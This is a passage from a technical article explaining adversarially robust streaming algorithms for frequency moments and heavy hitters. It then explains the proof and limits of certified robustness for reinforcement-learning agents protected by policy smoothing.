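$$\|z+q\|^2=\|z\|^2+\|q\|^2+2\langle z,q\rangle,$$

where $\langle z,q\rangle=\sum_i z_iq_i$. If the later updates concern different items from the earlier ones, the cross term $2\langle z,q\rangle$ is zero and the estimate is right. In the earlier example, 100 items each kept a count of 1 while an adversary changed $F_2$ 100,000 times by inserting and deleting copies of another item. With the split placed after the 100 items, the cross term is zero throughout, and adding the squares gives the correct answer every time.

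The estimate goes wrong when $q$ overlaps with $z$, as it does when the adversary deletes items from the earlier part. But then $q$ contains information about $z$, and the algorithm can use it. Three components do this:

1. The estimator keeps a guess $z'$ for $z$, which starts at zero, and proposes the answer $\|z-z'\|^2+\|z'+q\|^2$.
2. The corrector compares the proposal with an estimate of $\|z+q\|^2$ from $A$, which has seen the whole stream. If they roughly agree, the algorithm publishes the proposal. Otherwise it publishes the corrector's value.
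3. After each such error, the learner moves $z'$ a short way along the line of $z'+q$, in the direction that reduces the error.

The algorithm stores only the sketches $Az'$ and $Bz'$, not $z'$ itself. It can compute both because $z'$ is built entirely from past values of $q$, and the algorithm has maintained both sketches of $q$. This gradually gives $B$ a substitute for the part of the stream that it missed.

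### One correction in two dimensions

Suppose there are two items, a and b, and the earlier part of the stream left four copies of a and three of b. Then $z=(4,3)$ and $\|z\|^2=25$. The adversary deletes all four copies of a, so $q=(-4,0)$. The current counts are $(0,3)$, and the true $F_2$ is 9.

With $z'=(0,0)$, the estimator proposes $25+16=41$. This is 32 too high because it leaves out the cross term, $2\times4\times(-4)=-32$. The corrector finds the error and the algorithm publishes 9. Because the proposal was too high, the learner moves $z'$ toward $q$ by $\varepsilon$ times the distance from $z'$ to $z$, which for $\varepsilon=0.2$ is $0.2\times5=1$. The new guess is $(1,0)$, and the squared distance to $z$ falls from 25 to $3^2+3^2=18$.

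If the same $q$ comes up again, the estimator proposes $18+9=27$, which is still too high, and the learner takes another step:

| Corrections so far | Guess $z'$ | Squared distance to $z$ | Proposed answer (true value 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 25 | 41 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 18 | 27 |
| 2 | (1.85, 0) | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| 3 | (2.59, 0) | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| 4 | (3.25, 0) | 9.6 | 10.1 |

After four corrections, the proposal is within 20% of the true value. The guess still contains nothing about b, but this does no harm because $A$ supplies b's share of the total through $\|z-z'\|^2$. If the adversary starts deleting b, the proposals will become inaccurate again and the learner will also learn b's count.

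A single longer step would have taken the guess to $(4,0)$. For the short step, the algorithm needs only the two lengths and the sign of the error, all of which it can estimate from its sketches.

### Why the corrections run out

Write $r=z-z'$ for what the learner doesn't yet know, and $s=z'+q$. The current counts are $r+s$, and the estimator proposes $\|r\|^2+\|s\|^2$, so its error is always $2\langle r,s\rangle$. Suppose the proposal is too low by at least $\varepsilon\|r+s\|^2$. Then $\langle r,s\rangle$ is positive and $\|r+s\|^2$ is at least $\|r\|^2+\|s\|^2$, which is at least $2\|r\|\|s\|$. It follows that

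$$\langle r,s\rangle\ \ge\ \varepsilon\,\|r\|\,\|s\|.$$

Every error therefore proves that $s$ points partly along $r$. Moving $z'$ by $\alpha s$ changes the squared distance to $\|r\|^2-2\alpha\langle r,s\rangle+\alpha^2\|s\|^2$. With $\alpha=\varepsilon\|r\|/\|s\|$, this is at most

$$\|r\|^2-2\varepsilon^2\|r\|^2+\varepsilon^2\|r\|^2=(1-\varepsilon^2)\,\|r\|^2.$$

The same argument covers proposals that are too high, with the opposite sign and a slightly different constant. Since each correction removes a fixed fraction of the squared distance, the number of corrections is of order $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$, however often $F_2$ goes up and down. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, about 2,750 corrections bring a squared distance of $10^{12}$ down to 1.

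This limit also protects the corrector $A$, an ordinary linear sketch that an adversary could defeat with enough informative answers. After most updates, the adversary learns from $A$ only that the proposal was acceptable. Because there are few corrections, the possible sequences of replies are few enough for the bounded computation paths argument, so $A$ can withstand all of them if its failure probability is small enough.

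### New random signs and shorter streams

The attacks on linear sketches need a matrix that stays the same throughout the stream. The February algorithm is built from linear sketches but isn't one itself. Its memory depends on when each sketch started and which errors the corrector found, so two streams that end with the same counts can leave different contents in memory. The adversary therefore has no fixed matrix to learn. Old sketches give few informative answers, and new ones start with signs that earlier answers couldn't have revealed.

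Drawing new signs wouldn't be enough without the learner, because a new sketch can't recover the part of the stream it missed. $B$ is also a problem, because it has to help answer 500,000 adaptive queries if the split comes halfway through a million updates.

Gribelyuk and colleagues solve this by recursion. $\|z'+q\|^2$ is the size of a starting vector plus a stream of later updates, and the algorithm has only a sketch of the starting vector. Estimating it is therefore the original problem on a shorter stream. The algorithm splits that stream again, with a new sketch, guess and corrector each time, until it reaches single updates. The resulting tree of time intervals has on the order of $\log n$ levels, and only one sketch per level has to be active at a time. Errors add up across levels, so each level has to be more accurate than the final answer by a factor proportional to the number of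 levels.

When a learner changes its guess, the problem below it changes too, so the February algorithm starts a new interval there. Each sketch must then handle about $(\log n)^2/\alpha^4$ corrections, where $\alpha$ is the sketch's accuracy. The total memory is of order $\varepsilon^{-6}\log^{11}n$ bits, or about $\varepsilon^{-4}\log^{9.5}n$ if the sketches are protected by the differential privacy method instead of bounded computation paths. Both are far below $n$ for large enough $n$, which is enough to refute the conjecture. Chapter 7 of the monograph by Woodruff and Zhou presents these algorithms, although its introduction still lists as open whether non-linear sketches can help on such streams.

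The same paper gives an algorithm for finding heavy hitters, the items whose count is at least $\varepsilon$ times the norm. For each item, the algorithm adds $\varepsilon/2$ times the norm to its count, checks how much $F_2$ rises, and undoes the change. For a positive count, the rise is at least $1.25\,\varepsilon^2F_2$ if the item is a heavy hitter and at most $0.75\,\varepsilon^2F_2$ if its count is less than $\varepsilon/2$ times the norm. A robust estimate of $F_2$ with relative error of order $\varepsilon^2$ is accurate enough to distinguish the two cases. Subtracting the same amount finds heavy hitters with negative counts.

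### Quantities without a cross term

Many other quantities have no formula like the one for $\|z+q\|^2$. Gribelyuk and colleagues treat a broad class of them with the triangle inequality alone. Let $F$ be a measure of size that satisfies it and gives $v$ and $-v$ the same value. The estimator proposes $F(z-z')+F(z'+q)$, which is never too low. By the triangle inequality it is at most $F(z+q)+2F(z-z')$. If the proposal is at least five times the true value $F(z+q)$, then

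$$F(z+q)\ \le\ \tfrac12\,F(z-z').$$

The left side is the distance from $z$ to $-q$, so $-q$ is at least twice as close to $z$ as the old guess was. A few such corrections are enough, but the guarantee is much weaker than for $F_2$, because the proposal may be wrong by a constant factor and these factors multiply from level to level. The tree must therefore be shallow, which requires more memory. For any constant $C>1$, the theorem gives an algorithm that uses about $n^{1/C}$ times the memory of an ordinary sketch and has an approximation factor of $\kappa^{O(C)}$, where $\kappa>3$ is the ordinary sketch's factor. If we take the unknown constant in the exponent to be 1, then with a million items and $\kappa=4$, $C=2$ requires 1,000 times the memory and gives an answer within a factor of 16, while $C=3$ requires 100 times the memory and gives a factor of 64.

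In February this was the best guarantee for counting distinct items with memory below $n$. In July, *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved it to a relative error of $\varepsilon$ for every $F_p$ with $p$ between 0 and 2, using memory polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log n$. For $p$ above 2, even algorithms for fixed streams need memory that grows as a power of $n$, so no robust algorithm can match this memory bound.

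The July method recovers the cross term by representing the data in a Euclidean space. A simple code illustrates how this can work for $F_1$, the sum of the absolute counts. If 3 is written as 11100 and 5 as 11111, the codes differ in two places, so the squared Euclidean distance between them is 2, the same as the difference between the numbers. Such codes would be far too long to store in full, so the algorithm uses the representation only implicitly. Its learner fits the guess by regression on the list of past vectors for which the estimator failed.

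Robust estimates of $F_1$ also give algorithms for other problems, because many distances can be approximated by sums of absolute differences. The July paper uses this approach for the Earth Mover Distance, which is the least total work needed to turn one distribution of points into another, and for $k$-median clustering. These estimates are coarse, within a factor of order $d\log\Delta$ for points on a $d$-dimensional grid with side $\Delta$. The paper also estimates the entropy of the item counts to within an additive error of $\varepsilon$.

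### How far ordinary and robust algorithms correspond

Gribelyuk and colleagues also prove a limited equivalence between ordinary sketches and robust algorithms for norms. If a linear sketch of $s$ bits can distinguish vectors of norm at most 1 from vectors of norm above $D$ on fixed inputs, then there is a robust algorithm for the same norm with memory polynomial in $s$ and $\log n$ and an approximation factor of order $sD$. Conversely, a robust algorithm with $s$ bits of memory and factor $D$ on sufficiently long streams yields an ordinary linear sketch of order $s\log n$ bits.

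This result doesn't conflict with the attacks on linear sketches, because the robust algorithm isn't a linear sketch, and the linear sketch derived from a robust algorithm is guaranteed to work only on fixed inputs. But the conversion to a robust algorithm loses a lot of accuracy. A sketch with $s=100$ and $D=2$ becomes an algorithm whose answers may be off by a factor of about 200, ignoring constants. The conversion also holds only in the advice model, where the algorithm is given extra information that it doesn't have to compute and that may depend on the size of the problem but not on the data. The theorem covers only norms, so it doesn't apply to problems such as distinct-item counting, where doubling every count doesn't double the answer.

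### The November 2026 preprint

For $F_2$, the remaining gap was in how the bound depends on the accuracy $\varepsilon$. The February bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ at best, whereas fixed streams need only $1/\varepsilon^2$. A November 2026 preprint by Gribelyuk and colleagues makes two changes that close the gap up to logarithmic factors.

The algorithm can avoid the restarts by rescaling what the lower levels store. When the learner moves its guess by $\lambda(z'+q)$, the vector $z'+q$ becomes $(1+\lambda)(z'+q)$, so the problem on the level below changes only in scale. In the two-item example, the first correction turns $z'+q$ from $(-4,0)$ into $(-3,0)$, so the algorithm multiplies the numbers stored on the lower levels by 0.75 and keeps everything learned there. With the differential privacy method, this reduces the memory from $1/\varepsilon^4$ to $1/\varepsilon^3$, up to logarithmic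 factors.

The other change replaces the differential privacy method with a new mechanism for adaptive data analysis, the problem of answering many adaptive questions from one sample. The mechanism divides the sample into blocks and gives each data point a weight. It answers each question with the weighted average over the lowest block, plus a little noise. Each block is used to correct the block below it. If two neighbouring blocks disagree by too much, the mechanism adjusts their weights to bring them closer together, except that points in the top block always keep equal weights.

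The proof shows that some nearly equal set of weights would give accurate answers to all the questions, and that the adjustments move towards such weights, which limits the number of adjustments. Each block is allowed half the privacy loss of the block below it and makes a quarter as many adjustments. These changes cancel in the sample-size formula, so no block needs more than about $1/\alpha^2$ data points for answers within $\alpha$. Publishing $k$ noisy answers from the lowest block adds about $\sqrt k/\alpha$ data points. The best previous bound was about $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$, which for a million questions and $\alpha=0.1$ is 100,000 data points, ten times the new figure.

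For unrestricted data this nearly matches the known lower bound. If the set $\mathcal U$ of possible data points is finite and known, a variant of the mechanism needs about

$$\frac1{\alpha^2}+\min\Big(\frac{\sqrt k}{\alpha},\ \frac{\sqrt{\log|\mathcal U|}}{\alpha^2}\Big)$$

data points. The lower bound has $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal U|}/\alpha$ in place of the last term, so the two can still differ by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$.

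To use the mechanism on a stream, the algorithm treats each row of random signs as a data point and each $F_2$ query as a question about the rows. Answering about $1/\varepsilon^2$ adaptive queries then takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ memory, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ for a separate sketch per query. Cohen and Stemmer's attack shows that a linear sketch of this size can't stay accurate for many more queries than that, but the new recursion uses each sketch for only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ corrections.

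### What has been checked

Gribelyuk and colleagues state that their main results have been verified in Lean, a system that mechanically checks every step of a formal proof. They don't specify which theorems these are, and the proof files are in coauthor Samson Zhou's repository. Even with a complete Lean proof, a person would still have to confirm that the formal statements match the paper's theorems. No check by anyone outside the group is known.

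The preprint also reports that an AI system built on Google's Gemini 4 independently proved all of the preprint's results. The system comes from *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026), and Lin and Woodruff also co-wrote the preprint, so this isn't outside confirmation either. Lin and colleagues report that the system, using earlier Gemini models, reached 71% accuracy on a benchmark of research-level theorems, which is too low for its proofs to be accepted unread. Gribelyuk and colleagues say that ChatGPT materially affected the ideas and algorithms for adaptive data analysis, but that they developed the improved recursion for $F_2$ themselves.

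The refutation of the conjecture depends on none of this, since the February paper had already established it with a larger memory bound.

### The guarantees compared

All the robust algorithms in the tables assume an adversary that sees only the published answers. The 2026 bounds also assume a stream whose length is polynomial in $n$. These results have an error that can be made as small as desired:

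| Result | Quantity | Error | Memory | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021 | $F_2$ | factor $1\pm\varepsilon$ | $m^{2/5}$, times powers of $1/\varepsilon$ and logarithms | updates of bounded size |
| Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021 | distinct items | factor $1\pm\varepsilon$ | $m^{1/3}$, times powers of $1/\varepsilon$ and logarithms | none |
| Gribelyuk and colleagues, February | $F_2$ | factor $1\pm\varepsilon$ | about $\varepsilon^{-4}\log^{9.5}n$ | updates of size polynomial in $n$ |
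| Gribelyuk and colleagues, February | heavy hitters | may include items down to half the threshold | polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log n$ | updates of size polynomial in $n$ |
| Gribelyuk and colleagues, July | $F_p$ for $0\le p\le2$ | factor $1\pm\varepsilon$ | polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log n$ | $p$ is a constant |
| Gribelyuk and colleagues, July | entropy | $\pm\varepsilon$ | polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log n$ | none |
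| Gribelyuk and colleagues, November | $F_2$ | factor $1\pm\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ times a power of $\log n$ | counts polynomial in $n$ |

The results for more general quantities allow much larger errors:

| Result | Quantity | Approximation factor | Memory | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gribelyuk and colleagues, February | symmetric functions | $\kappa^{O(C)}$ | about $n^{1/C}$ times an ordinary sketch | approximate triangle inequality; an ordinary sketch with factor $\kappa$ |
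| Gribelyuk and colleagues, July | Earth Mover Distance | order $d\log\Delta$ | polynomial in $d$ and $\log(m\Delta)$ | points on a grid |
| Gribelyuk and colleagues, July | $k$-median cost | order $d\log\Delta$ | polynomial in $k$, $d$ and $\log\Delta$ | points on a grid |
| Gribelyuk and colleagues, July | norms | order $sD$ | polynomial in $s$ and $\log n$ | a linear sketch of $s$ bits with gap $D$; advice |

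### Cost at ordinary sizes

Logarithmic factors that matter little in a proof can make an algorithm impractical. For a million possible items, $\log_2n$ is about 20. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and all constants set to 1, the February algorithm's memory formula, $\varepsilon^{-4}\log^{9.5}n$, gives about $2\times10^{16}$ bits. An exact 20-bit counter for every item takes $2\times10^7$ bits and withstands every adversary. By this formula, the February algorithm uses less memory than exact counting only when there are more than about $10^{19}$ possible items.

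The November bound might be much better, but it doesn't specify the power of $\log n$. For a million items and $1/\varepsilon^2=100$, it beats exact counting only if the hidden factor is below about $\log^4 n$. The recursion already contributes three powers of $\log n$, two from the higher accuracy at each level and one from the number of levels. The numbers in each sketch add at least a fourth.

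These are upper bounds from proofs with unoptimized constant factors, so a careful implementation could need far less memory. The theorems also don't bound the running time. The heavy-hitter algorithm, for instance, tests every possible item after every update, so a million possible items would require a million tests per update.

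## The theorem behind policy smoothing

Robust streaming algorithms deny the adversary useful knowledge of their random choices, either by drawing new ones or by revealing little about the old ones. Policy smoothing draws new ones at every step. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise $\delta_t$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, to whatever observation reaches it, and then acts on the result:

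$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid o_t+\epsilon_t+\delta_t),\qquad \delta_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

At each step, a smoothed policy acts on a single noisy copy of its observation, rather than taking a vote over many copies as a smoothed classifier does, so it needs no more computation than the original policy. Its behaviour is random, and the guarantee is about how often it succeeds.

### The guarantee

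Kumar and colleagues model an episode as an exchange between two systems. The first contains the environment and the agent, and in each round it produces a token $\tau_t$ consisting of the current state, its observation and the previous action. The second contains the adversary and the noise, and it returns the offset $\eta_t=\epsilon_t+\delta_t$. The adversary may randomize its choice of $\epsilon_t$, which can depend on the current token and all earlier tokens and offsets. It therefore knows the true state, the true observation and all past noise, but it must choose $\epsilon_t$ before the agent draws $\delta_t$.

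Success can be any yes-or-no property of the finished episode, such as a total reward of at least 15, or a robot that never fell over. If the smoothed agent succeeds with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks it, then under every such adversary

$$\Pr[\text{success}]\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This is the formula for smoothed classifiers, with $B$ now covering the whole episode. A matching upper bound, with a plus sign in place of the minus, limits how much an adversary can raise the probability of an event. If a smoothed robot falls in 1% of unattacked runs, an adversary with $B=\sigma$ can make it fall in at most about 9%.

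### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

The formula depends on the task and the policy only through $p$, so the proof has to find the worst case over all tasks and policies as well as over all adversaries. For a fixed adversary, the Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the worst case. Suppose that only four different episodes can occur:

| Episode | Probability without attack | Probability with attack | Ratio |
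|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10% | 40% | 4 |

The agent succeeds 70% of the time without an attack, but we don't know which episodes count as successes. If they are episodes 1, 3 and 4, the attack raises the success rate to 80%, but if they are episodes 1 and 2, it lowers the rate to 30%. According to the lemma, we can always find the worst case by taking episodes in order of their ratio, lowest first, until their unattacked probabilities add up to $p$. Any other selection with the same total includes episodes with higher ratios, so its success rate under attack is higher.

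Statisticians use the same ordering to decide between two hypotheses. Here, the episodes with the highest ratios are the strongest evidence of an attack.

### From any adversary to a single shift

Real episodes form a continuum, and the ratio compares the probability densities of a complete transcript of tokens and offsets. When the adversary reacts, the region of low ratios can have a very complicated shape. Kumar and colleagues simplify the adversary in stages and ensure that no stage raises the lower bound.

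The first stage removes the adversary's randomness. As in the proof for sketch switching, an adversary whose coin tosses are fixed to some particular outcome does at least as much damage as the randomized one. At each step of the episode, the proof replaces the random choice with the perturbation that makes success least likely given everything so far. It keeps the definition of success fixed during these replacements, then applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma again to find the worst-case definition under the new, deterministic adversary.

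Next, if the adversary would finish an episode with some budget left, the proof enlarges its last perturbation until the squared lengths of all the perturbations add up to exactly $B^2$. The total is then the same in every episode, however the adversary divides it.

The density ratio now becomes simple. The density of a transcript is a product of two kinds of factors: the probability of each token given everything before it, and the density of each offset. The environment and the agent respond to the offsets in the same way whether or not part of an offset came from an adversary, so the token factors are the same in both cases and cancel. Only the Gaussian factors remain:

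$$\ln(\text{ratio})=\sum_t\frac{2\,\eta_t\cdot\epsilon_t-\|\epsilon_t\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t\eta_t\cdot\epsilon_t-\frac{B^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

In the worst case, the successful transcripts are therefore those for which $\sum_t\eta_t\cdot\epsilon_t$ is below some cut-off, where $\epsilon_t$ is the perturbation the adversary chooses after seeing the earlier part of the transcript.

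The last stage of the proof works backwards from the end, moving the whole budget to the first step. Once everything before the last perturbation is fixed, that perturbation is a fixed vector and the boundary between success and failure is flat. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so the probability of success depends only on the perturbation's length. The proof can therefore rotate the perturbation to point along the first coordinate without changing any probabilities.

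The last perturbation now depends only on the remaining budget. The last two perturbations therefore form a single vector covering both steps, and another rotation puts that vector's full length into the first coordinate of the earlier step. Repeating this removes one perturbation at a time.

Suppose that $B=1$ and the adversary uses a perturbation of size 0.6 at the first of three steps. If the agent then moves right, the adversary uses a perturbation of size 0.8 at the second step and none at the third. If the agent moves left, the adversary uses perturbations of size 0.48 and 0.64 at those steps. Since $0.48^2+0.64^2=0.8^2$, the proof can replace both continuations with a perturbation of size 0.8 at the second step. It then replaces the perturbations of size 0.6 and 0.8 with a single perturbation of size 1 at the first step.

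This leaves an adversary that adds $B$ to one coordinate of the first observation and then does nothing. The worst case for it is a task in which the agent succeeds when the noise in that coordinate is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, a cut-off that gives success probability $p$ without an attack. The attack shifts the coordinate by $B$, so the probability of success falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)-B}{\sigma}\Big)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big).$$

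Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) summarise the argument in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* by saying that any deterministic adversary can be transformed into this one. The transformation also changes the set of successes, because rotating the adversary's perturbation rotates the boundary between success and failure. So the argument doesn't show that disturbing one coordinate of the first observation is the best attack on a given agent. In Pong, that coordinate is a single pixel of the first frame, and changing it would probably achieve nothing.

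### Why reacting does not lower the bound

The earlier two-step example illustrates the proof. The adversary pushes the second observation up by 1 after a move to the right and down by 1 after a move to the left. The worst boundary then has a jump, because success means a second observation below some level $c$ after a move to the right and above $-c$ after a move to the left.

If we turn the left half of the picture upside down, the two pieces of the boundary join into one straight line, and the attacked distribution becomes the original Gaussian shifted up by 1. The flip doesn't change any probabilities because the noise is symmetric. With $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.9$, the success rate under attack is $\Phi(1.28-1)\approx0.61$, the same as for an adversary that always pushes upwards.

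An adversary can also react by changing the size of its perturbations, but this doesn't affect the bound. For an unattacked episode, let $\epsilon_t$ be the perturbation the adversary would have added at step $t$. Each term $\eta_t\cdot\epsilon_t$ is then like the winnings from a fair bet on Gaussian noise, with the length of $\epsilon_t$ as the stake. The gambler may set each stake after seeing the earlier results, but the squared stakes must add up to $B^2$. Under any betting strategy, the total winnings have the same Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma B$. In an attacked episode the standard deviation is the same and the mean is $B^2$, so the attack always shifts the total by exactly $B/\sigma$ standard deviations.

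The same fact appears in research on privacy. A mechanism satisfies $\mu$-Gaussian differential privacy if its outputs on two neighbouring databases are at least as hard to tell apart as single draws from two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and $\mu$. *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Smith and Thakurta, 2022) proves that an analyst can choose both the queries and their privacy parameters $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$ in response to earlier answers, and the whole interaction satisfies $\mu_0$-Gaussian differential privacy as long as $\sum_i\mu_i^2\le\mu_0^2$. The same condition applies when the analyst fixes everything in advance. *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela, 2022) proves this independently by a different method.

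Smith and Thakurta's proof constructs a simulator that starts from a single Gaussian number. As each query arrives, the simulator multiplies that number by the query's share of the budget and adds suitably correlated noise, which gives answers with exactly the same distribution as the real ones. Each simulated answer doesn't depend on later queries, so the proof holds whether or not the analyst fixed them in advance.

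For a smoothed policy, the two databases become "no attack" and "attack", and the privacy parameter of step $t$ is $\|\epsilon_t\|_2/\sigma$. A simulator could then produce the entire episode from one Gaussian number, with mean 0 if there is no attack and mean $B/\sigma$ if there is. The episode's success or failure can't distinguish the two cases better than this number does, so the attack can't change the success rate by more than the shift in mean allows. This proves the bound of Kumar and colleagues with a shorter argument.

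Privacy theory also covers defences that react to their input. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) certifies an image classifier that makes a noisy measurement of an image, uses it to decide which parts matter, and then makes a second noisy measurement with the other parts masked. It shows that this classifier has the same certified radius as one that makes a single measurement with equivalent noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the same theory to a model that removes noise from an image over many steps. In both papers the attacker alters a single image before the defence runs, whereas in policy smoothing the attacker can react too.

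Reacting can still help an adversary in a particular task, as it did in one version of the two-step example. It may bring the adversary closer to the bound but not past it, because the bound already assumes that every part of the budget does as much harm as possible.

### Values of the bound

Only $p$ and the ratio $B/\sigma$ matter:

| Success rate without attack | $B=0.5\,\sigma$ | $B=\sigma$ | $B=2\,\sigma$ |
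|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The guarantee weakens much less for a very reliable agent. At $B=2\sigma$, an agent that fails one time in a hundred still succeeds at least 63% of the time, while an agent that fails one time in ten might succeed only 24% of the time. But the budget an agent can tolerate grows slowly with its reliability. The bound stays above one half until $B$ reaches $1.28\,\sigma$ for $p=0.9$, $2.33\,\sigma$ for $p=0.99$ and $3.09\,\sigma$ for $p=0.999$.

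The theorem also bounds the expected total reward, because it applies separately to every threshold. If the score is a non-negative whole number, its average is the sum of the probabilities of scoring at least 1, at least 2, and so on. Suppose a smoothed agent scores at least 1 with probability 0.99, at least 2 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.5, and never scores above 3. Its average score is 2.39. For $B=\sigma$, the table gives a guaranteed average of $0.91+0.61+0.16=1.68$. In practice, the defender has to estimate these probabilities from sampled episodes, which lowers the guarantee a little further.

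### The effect of episode length

Many attacks have a limit $e$ on the Euclidean length of each perturbation. Over $H$ steps, as Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) note in *Breaking the Barrier*, this amounts to an episode budget of

$$B=e\sqrt H.$$

If $e=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the per-step limit on the perturbation is a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise in one coordinate. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time without an attack then has a guaranteed success rate of 0.78 for episodes of 25 steps, 0.61 for 100 steps, 0.24 for 400 steps and 0.003 for 1,600 steps. To keep the guarantee at 0.61 when the episode grows from 100 to 400 steps, the defender must either double the noise or accept a guarantee that holds only for half the per-step limit.

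An episode budget of $e\sqrt H$ also permits attacks that the per-step limit forbids, such as putting all of $B$ into one step. Ruling these out would not strengthen the theorem's guarantee in the worst case. Suppose an agent adds up one coordinate of its noisy observations over the whole episode and succeeds if the sum is below a threshold. With $\sigma=0.1$, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1 after 100 steps and 2 after 400. An adversary that adds 0.01 at every step shifts the sum by 1 after 100 steps and by 4 after 400. Measured in standard deviations, the shift grows from one to two, because the constant bias accumulates while the noise partly averages out.

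The growth would be worse if the steps combined by addition. Under "pure" differential privacy, the parameters of successive queries add up, while Gaussian parameters combine as the square root of the sum of their squares (*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, 2026). A hundred steps with parameter 0.1 total 10 under pure differential privacy but 1 under the Gaussian rule.

### Tight in the worst case

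Kumar and colleagues show that the bound is tight by constructing a one-step game that attains it. The agent takes a rewarded action if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is at most $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ above the true value, and an unrewarded action otherwise. Without an attack, the agent earns the reward with probability $p$. An adversary that adds $B$ to the first coordinate reduces this probability to exactly $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma)$.

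A better guarantee therefore requires information about the policy or the environment beyond $p$, $B$ and $\sigma$. A particular task may be much safer than the formula indicates. In an extreme case, an agent ignores its observations and succeeds 90% of the time by luck. No observation attack can affect it, but the bound for $B=\sigma$ is still 0.61.

Smaller differences arise from how strongly the parts of an episode depend on each other. Suppose an agent plays 16 rounds and wins 14.4 of them on average. In one version of the game, a single noisy observation decides all 16 rounds together, so the agent wins all of them with probability 0.9 and none otherwise. An adversary with $B=\sigma$ can reduce the average to $16\times0.61\approx9.8$ wins. In the other version, the rounds don't affect each other and the agent wins each with probability 0.9, so the adversary has to divide its budget among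 them. If it fixes the shares in advance, its best plan is to use $0.25\,\sigma$ on every round, and the agent wins at least 13.6 rounds on average.

Kumar and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their certificates guarantee little for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has scored 21 points. Only the ball's momentum and the paddles' positions carry over from one point to the next, so a perturbation has a limited effect on the final score. In the environment that attains the bound, by contrast, a single perturbation affects all the reward.

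### Fresh and secret noise

The theorem fails if the adversary can predict the noise. Suppose $\sigma=1$ and an agent succeeds if its noisy observation lies within 1.645 of the true value, which happens 90% of the time. With $B=1$, an adversary that can't see the noise has to guess which way to push, and it reduces the success rate to about 74%. An adversary that sees the noise first can always push in the same direction as the noise. The agent then succeeds only if the noise is within 0.645 of zero, which happens 48% of the time, less than the theorem's minimum of 61%.

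A defender therefore needs a random number generator that the adversary can't predict, and must add the noise at a point that the adversary can't observe. The threat model excludes an attacker who can read and alter the observation after the agent has added its noise. Reusing one noise vector throughout an episode would also be unsafe, for the same reason that fixed signs make an AMS sketch unsafe.

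### Euclidean length

The budget measures perturbations by their Euclidean length over all coordinates and steps. This suits attacks that change a few numbers a lot, or many numbers very slightly, but it is much less suited to attacks with a separate cap on every pixel. As Lyu and colleagues explain, a cap of $c$ on each of $d$ coordinates allows a perturbation of Euclidean length up to $c\sqrt d$, and several earlier papers show that this factor of $\sqrt d$ is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions.

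For the $84\times84$ images that Atari agents usually receive, $\sqrt d$ is 84. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 shades, changing every pixel by one shade has length 0.33. Doing this at each of 100 steps requires $B=3.3$, which is $33\,\sigma$ for $\sigma=0.1$, and the guarantee is practically zero. With the same noise, $B=\sigma$ allows a change of only about a thirtieth of a shade per pixel at each step. A viewer would not notice a change of one shade, so the theorem gives almost no useful guarantee for images against this type of attack.

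The noise also has the same standard deviation in every coordinate. If a robot's observations include positions in metres and angles in radians, a given budget allows the same numerical change in either, although a change in one may be far more dangerous than in the other. The guarantee therefore depends on the units used for the observations.

### Observations, environment and memory

The token factors cancel in the proof because the adversary affects the agent only through its observations. An adversary that could move the ball, block the agent's actions or alter the rewards would change the token probabilities, and the density ratio would then contain terms that the noise does not limit.

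Atari agents typically choose an action from the last few frames, so each frame influences several decisions. Kumar and colleagues assume that the adversary can alter a frame only when it first arrives. This assumption is realistic if the attacker can interfere with the camera but not with the agent's memory. The agent also adds its noise when the frame arrives, and stores the perturbed, noisy frame for later use.

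Drawing new noise each time the agent reuses a frame would weaken the guarantee. If every frame influences four decisions, the agent would receive four copies of the same perturbation, each with different noise. Together these count as a perturbation of twice the length, since $\sqrt4=2$. For $p=0.9$ and $B=\sigma$, the guaranteed success rate would fall from 0.61 to 0.24. The guarantee weakens in the same way for an agent that votes over many noisy copies of each observation, as smoothed classifiers do. With 100 copies, the effective budget is ten times as large. Sun and colleagues normally have their agents combine many noisy copies at each step, but they use only one copy per step when computing bounds on total reward.

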